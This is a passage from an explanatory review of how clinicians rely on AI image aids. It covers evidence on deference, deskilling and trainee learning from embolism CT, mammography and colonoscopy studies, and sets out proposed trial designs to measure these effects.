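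Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its reliability score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-based tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. A long chain of reasoning beside a scan is therefore poor evidence that the model interpreted the scan correctly.

Asking the model again isn't a safe check either. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they got only 86% of questions right on all 16 tries (four tries at each of four versions). Across the 18 models, an average of about half of these failures came from questions that a model got wrong every time, so asking again would not expose them. A second model may not help, since 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version in one group of questions.

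The images were everyday scenes, so these percentages don't carry over to medical scans or to classifiers trained on such scans. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found similar weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. A radiologist who asks a general model how many nodules a scan shows, or which side they are on, is relying on the skills where models failed most often in Kelly and colleagues' test.

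### Rules for trust

The evidence supports three working rules. Readers should search the whole image before they take the absence of software marks as reassurance. When they disagree with the model, they should look again, then consider how often it has been right at their hospital when it disagreed in the same direction about the same kind of finding. If the software flags an image as unfamiliar, they should disregard the prediction rather than trust it a little less.

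None of these experiments tested the effect of giving readers such rules, and people don't always follow rules they know. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, yet those who received advice with planted errors still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites chest X-ray research in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

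Individual readers also can't work out a model's track record. Sánchez gives the example of a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone outside the company that made it had tested it. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one alert at a time and couldn't see the overall results.

Hospitals can do the counting, but the dangerous cases are rare. To estimate the 69% in the first example to within five percentage points, a hospital would need about 330 disagreements with known outcomes, which would take about 1,270 cases to collect. In the rare-disease example, only 0.8 patients per 1,000 have a disease that the expert flags and the model misses, so collecting 100 such patients would take about 125,000 images. Several hospitals could pool their records, but the resulting estimate would mix different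 scanners and patient populations and might not be accurate for any one hospital.

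## What happens when experts use an aid for months or years

Most experiments on image aids last a few hours or weeks. Experts who use the same aid for years may learn when it tends to be wrong, stop checking it, or lose some of their ability to interpret images without it. The evidence on these changes comes mainly from hospital records and a few large trials in radiology and colonoscopy.

### Pulmonary embolism in an American hospital system

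*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 CT scans read by 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024. Doctors had ordered the scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. Eight sites in one hospital system adopted the same software at different times between August 2019 and July 2022.

The software is an image classifier, trained on over 15,000 scans, that labels each scan as showing a clot or not. When it finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert, with a heat map over the key image. Otherwise it shows a grey mark. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the scan, so the software acted more as a second check than as triage.

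The table shows how the software's answers compared with the radiologists' final diagnoses.

| | Radiologist diagnosed a clot | Radiologist did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software flagged a clot | 8.9% of scans | 1.7% |
| Software did not | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The average radiologist agreed with 84% of the software's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. Radiologists disagreed with about as many positive findings as negative ones, but clots are rare, so there were fewer positive findings and the disagreements made up a larger share of them. The same gap could appear if radiologists ignored the software completely, so it does not establish Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' interpretation that radiologists accept negative findings more readily.

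Radiologists rejected about 30% of the software's positive findings in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate stayed roughly level. Throughout, they diagnosed clots in 2% to 3% of the scans in which the software had found none.

### Learning or deference

The rejection rate may have fallen because radiologists learned to trust a good model, or because they stopped checking it. Two hypothetical histories of 100 positive findings per year show why we can't determine which happened from the rejection rate.

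| | Learning | Deference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings that are real clots | 88 | 70 |
| Rejected in the first year | 12 false, 18 real | 30 false |
| Rejected in year two | 12 false | 12 false |
| Result of the change | 18 fewer missed clots | 18 more patients treated for clots they don't have |

In both histories, rejections fall from 30 to 12. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues leave the question open, and add that radiologists may also agree because they fear being sued over a missed clot.

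Some of the fall may have causes other than radiologists changing their minds. Radiologists stayed in the data for an average of only 1.7 years, so many of those reading in later years were different people. Accepting 18 more of every 100 of the software's positive findings should have raised the share of scans diagnosed with a clot by about two percentage points, but that share only went from 10.11% before the rollout to 10.25% after. A change in the patients may have hidden the rise, since the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. Or the software may have raised fewer false alarms in later years, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues report that its core functions stayed the same.

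Of 35,896 patients with a first scan, 1,375 had another within 30 days. When only the radiologist had detected a clot on the first scan, radiologist and software both found no clot on 54% of the second scans. When only the software had detected one, both found no clot on 65% of the second scans and both detected a clot on 31%.

Treatment can dissolve a clot, and a new one can form within a month, so the 54% is not the radiologists' error rate. Even when radiologist and software had agreed on a clot the first time, they agreed on one again in only 36% of second scans. Judging from the percentages, the groups were also very small, about 48 patients in the first case and 26 in the second. The radiologists reading the second scan could see the software's output, so their answer was not an independent check on it.

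An independent standard would have helped. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) describes a study in which radiologists read 3,856 scans for brain aneurysms without seeing the software's results. The researchers could then count 55 true aneurysms that the software had found and the radiologists had not reported. Even this standard seems incomplete, because the published figures fit a total that includes only aneurysms found by the software or the radiologists, which would leave out any that both missed.

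### Differences between radiologists

Some radiologists rejected half of the software's positive findings, and others rejected almost none. The most sceptical 5% in each year rejected at least 65% of these findings at the start, at least 30% by year two and at least 50% by year five. Women rejected 12% on average and men 18%. Years of experience made no clear difference.

Chance probably accounts for much of this spread. The median radiologist read 5.4 of these scans a month, which means about seven positive findings a year. If every radiologist had the same 13% chance of rejecting each one, 38% of them would reject none of their seven and 23% would reject two or more. A department that used such figures to pick out careless or stubborn radiologists would often pick the wrong people.

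The researchers also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the image behind an alert. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of positive findings, compared with 81% both for those who rarely did so and for those who did so most often. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists who rarely did so ignore the alerts, while those who did so most often examine them critically. If so, a hospital that tracked only the rejection rate could not distinguish between these two groups.

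The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, and patients' death rates hardly changed. The increase is hard to attribute to the software, because demand for scans was already growing before it arrived and fewer radiologists were reading them. The researchers plan to use the staggered rollout to estimate the software's effect.

### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial avoids many of these problems. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The women joined between April 2021 and December 2022.

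In the AI-supported group, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also supported the radiologists in detecting cancers. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of a woman's last one. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the trial that Sánchez reports.

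| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything below 1.20, so the trial shows that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

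The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but about two thirds of it comes from finding more cancers at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the interval-cancer rate had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, finding 6.4 cancers per 1,000 instead of 5.0 would still have raised sensitivity to 78%. Some of the additional cancers would have caused symptoms only years later, and some perhaps never. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither breast cancer deaths nor overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

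The trial tested triage and detection support together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. The 44% fall in radiologists' workload almost certainly comes from triage, since using one reader instead of two for nearly nine in ten mammograms would reduce the workload by about that much. Removing a second reader can't by itself increase the number of cancers found. The most likely causes of the increase are the software's marks and the warning that a high score gives, but the trial's design doesn't separate their effects.

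Software can also help without marking the image. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's results. If the software's score was high enough, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This also worked better than conventional reading, and it kept the first readings independent. To measure how much triage and marks each contributed to the Swedish trial's results, researchers would need four groups of women: one with triage only, one with marks only, one with both and one with neither.

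MASAI also didn't test whether the radiologists could still read as well without the software. A screening programme could find more cancers every year while its radiologists slowly lost skill, and nobody would notice until the software failed.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

The study that made deskilling a public worry examined colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches live video of the bowel for growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

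*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was installed with those done without it in the three months after.

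| | Before the software arrived | Afterwards, software off | Afterwards, software on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the software and were less motivated and focused without it.

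The researchers list many limitations, one of which is serious. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres replaced the screening patients with patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long each search took, and no comparison group of doctors who never got the software.

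The last column of the table fits this explanation, because detection with the software on was also lower than before the software arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload would lower both later figures. Deskilling could also lower both, but only if the software failed to make up for the lost skill.

The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 against 0.062), so the missed growths may mostly have been less dangerous.

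Even if the fall is real, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months, but they could easily get used to waiting for the software to mark one. In letters responding to the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the software was on. We can't tell from the study whether the cause was a lapse of attention, which might disappear within days of switching the software off, or a loss of skill, which would take much longer to rebuild.

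In an interview carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". Four months after publication, they and a colleague replied to the letters, calling the work hypothesis-generating and asking for trials to test whether the effect is real. The second description fits the evidence better. Sánchez also classes this kind of before-and-after result as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect.

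### Later colonoscopy studies

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at one Japanese hospital where half of the examination rooms had the detection software. They compared 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients beforehand got better over time, even in the rooms without the software. In those rooms, the other doctors neither improved nor declined.

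This is reassuring about deskilling but not conclusive. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) points out that the study covered a single hospital, excluded beginners and had developers of the software on its research team. Like the Polish study, the study had no group of doctors who never used the software, so the better doctors might have improved anyway.

A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), draws a more negative conclusion from the same data. Doctors without the software found more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with tiny growths. It may, but invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so the large difference in cancers may also mean that sicker patients went to the rooms without the software, despite the matching.

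The largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026), measured the overall effect of installing detection software at randomly selected American veterans' hospitals. According to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, 42 sites received the software and 97 served as controls, and installing it raised the odds of finding an adenoma by 22%. The detection rate rose by four percentage points at the equipped sites and fell slightly at the others, according to AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

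While the software was available, it more than made up for any skill these doctors may have lost. No one knows what would happen if a hospital switched it off.

### Whether a lost skill matters

Some doctors aren't worried that AI will erode their skills. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once feared that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, those colleagues can deal with many of these complications without opening the abdomen.

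The comparison works if the new technology also handles its own failures. An image aid gives no sign when it misses a cancer, and to notice the miss, readers need the skill they may lose by relying on the aid. The argument for keeping that skill weakens as models make fewer mistakes that readers could catch, although hospitals would still need people who can read images when the software is down.

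In one of the letters about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that a doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for growths can pay more attention to inspecting the whole bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need to work without the software. Their hope is reasonable, but nobody has yet measured whether doctors use the freed attention this way.

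### Trainees

Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill, a risk that *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls "never-skilling". Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, explains that this could happen if the software does the difficult part of every case, because trainees would get fewer chances to struggle, make mistakes and find out why they were wrong.

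There is almost no direct evidence on how years of using an aid affect trainees' learning. The Polish doctors were all experienced, and the Japanese study excluded beginners. Short experiments show that wrong advice misleads junior trainees more than senior ones, but they don't measure long-term effects. Wu lists the effects on trainees' accuracy, speed of learning and independence as questions still to study.

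The closest randomised evidence comes from programming. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted group did especially badly at finding errors in code, which is close to the skill a radiologist needs to supervise a model. But the experiment lasted only one session, while a trainee radiologist reads thousands of cases under a supervisor who corrects them.

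An aid could also teach. Wu suggests that software could go through all the cases a trainee has read and point out recurring mistakes, which no supervisor has time to do. The better Japanese doctors improved, which hints that people can learn from an aid's marks, but the weaker doctors, who had the most to learn, did not. The editorial on that study concludes that they may need structured feedback as well as the software.

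### Measures to preserve skill

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now." Researchers have proposed several solutions but haven't tested most of them.

The most common proposal for preserving experts' unaided skill is regular reading without the aid. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of work or simulation with the software off, and Levartovsky and Kopylov want the same for trainees. Nobody has compared doctors who have such sessions with doctors who don't. In the colonoscopy studies, the Polish doctors did 47% of their later examinations with the software off, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule, and their unaided detection still fell. If the software caused that fall, practice alone did not prevent it. The unaided sessions might also need feedback, or a reason for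 the doctor to concentrate.

Wu proposes that trainees interpret each image before the software reveals its assessment. Experts tend to find this human-first order slower and less useful, but trainees may gain more from it because comparing the two readings is part of the lesson. Experiments have tested how this order affects the immediate decision, but not how it affects people's abilities a year later.

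Doctors have a longer history of receiving feedback on errors. Veeva's *Improving colonoscopy quality for colorectal cancer screening* lists a randomised trial in American veterans' hospitals that sends doctors their detection rates twice a year, with local and national figures for comparison. Similar reports could show each doctor's results with and without an AI aid, although the trial itself does not study AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing the two separately, because a good combined figure can hide a decline in unaided work.

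Overrides are easy to monitor because the software can log them, but the embolism study shows that the override rate means little by itself. A hospital would learn more by having specialists re-read a random sample of the positive findings that radiologists accepted, without seeing the software's output or the first radiologist's reading. In the invented histories above, re-reading 100 accepted findings from year two would find about 20 false ones in the deference history and none in the learning history.

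Hospitals have to monitor the software as well as the people. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its program, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. A hospital that kept the same rule after the update would send different women to a second reader. Its radiologists' override rate might also change, even if they read mammograms as before.

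### Data that would settle the question

The most useful study would randomise when hospitals or individual readers get an aid, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison. Every reader would take an unaided test before the aid arrives and every six months afterwards. The tests need to be equally difficult and use new images with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy or follow-up. Records of ordinary work can't replace these tests, because readers probably use an aid most on hard cases. As *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* explains, a link between heavy use and poor later performance could then be due to the harder cases.

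In colonoscopy, researchers could measure doctors' unaided performance on ordinary patients by switching the software off on randomly chosen days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, they would need about 820 unaided examinations in each group. For a fall of two percentage points, they would need about 7,800 in each group. Both numbers would need to be larger because examinations by the same doctor tend to have similar results. The Polish study was too small to detect a modest decline, but a network the size of the American veterans' hospitals could detect one within a few months.

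After a year of using the aid, some readers should also work without it for several weeks, with tests at the start and end of those weeks. If their unaided accuracy dropped at first but soon recovered, the problem would be attention, and a hospital could address it by warning readers when the software is off. If their accuracy stayed low, the aid would have weakened their skill.

Trainees need a separate trial with three groups. One group would use the aid from the first day, a second would see its output only after giving their own reading, and a third would train without it for the first year or two. At the end of training, all three would take the same two tests, one without an aid and one with an aid that makes some mistakes. If the first group did as well as the others on both tests, training programmes could stop restricting trainees' use of the aid. If the first group did well only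 when the aid was right, those trainees would be relying on the aid in place of the skill they need to supervise it.
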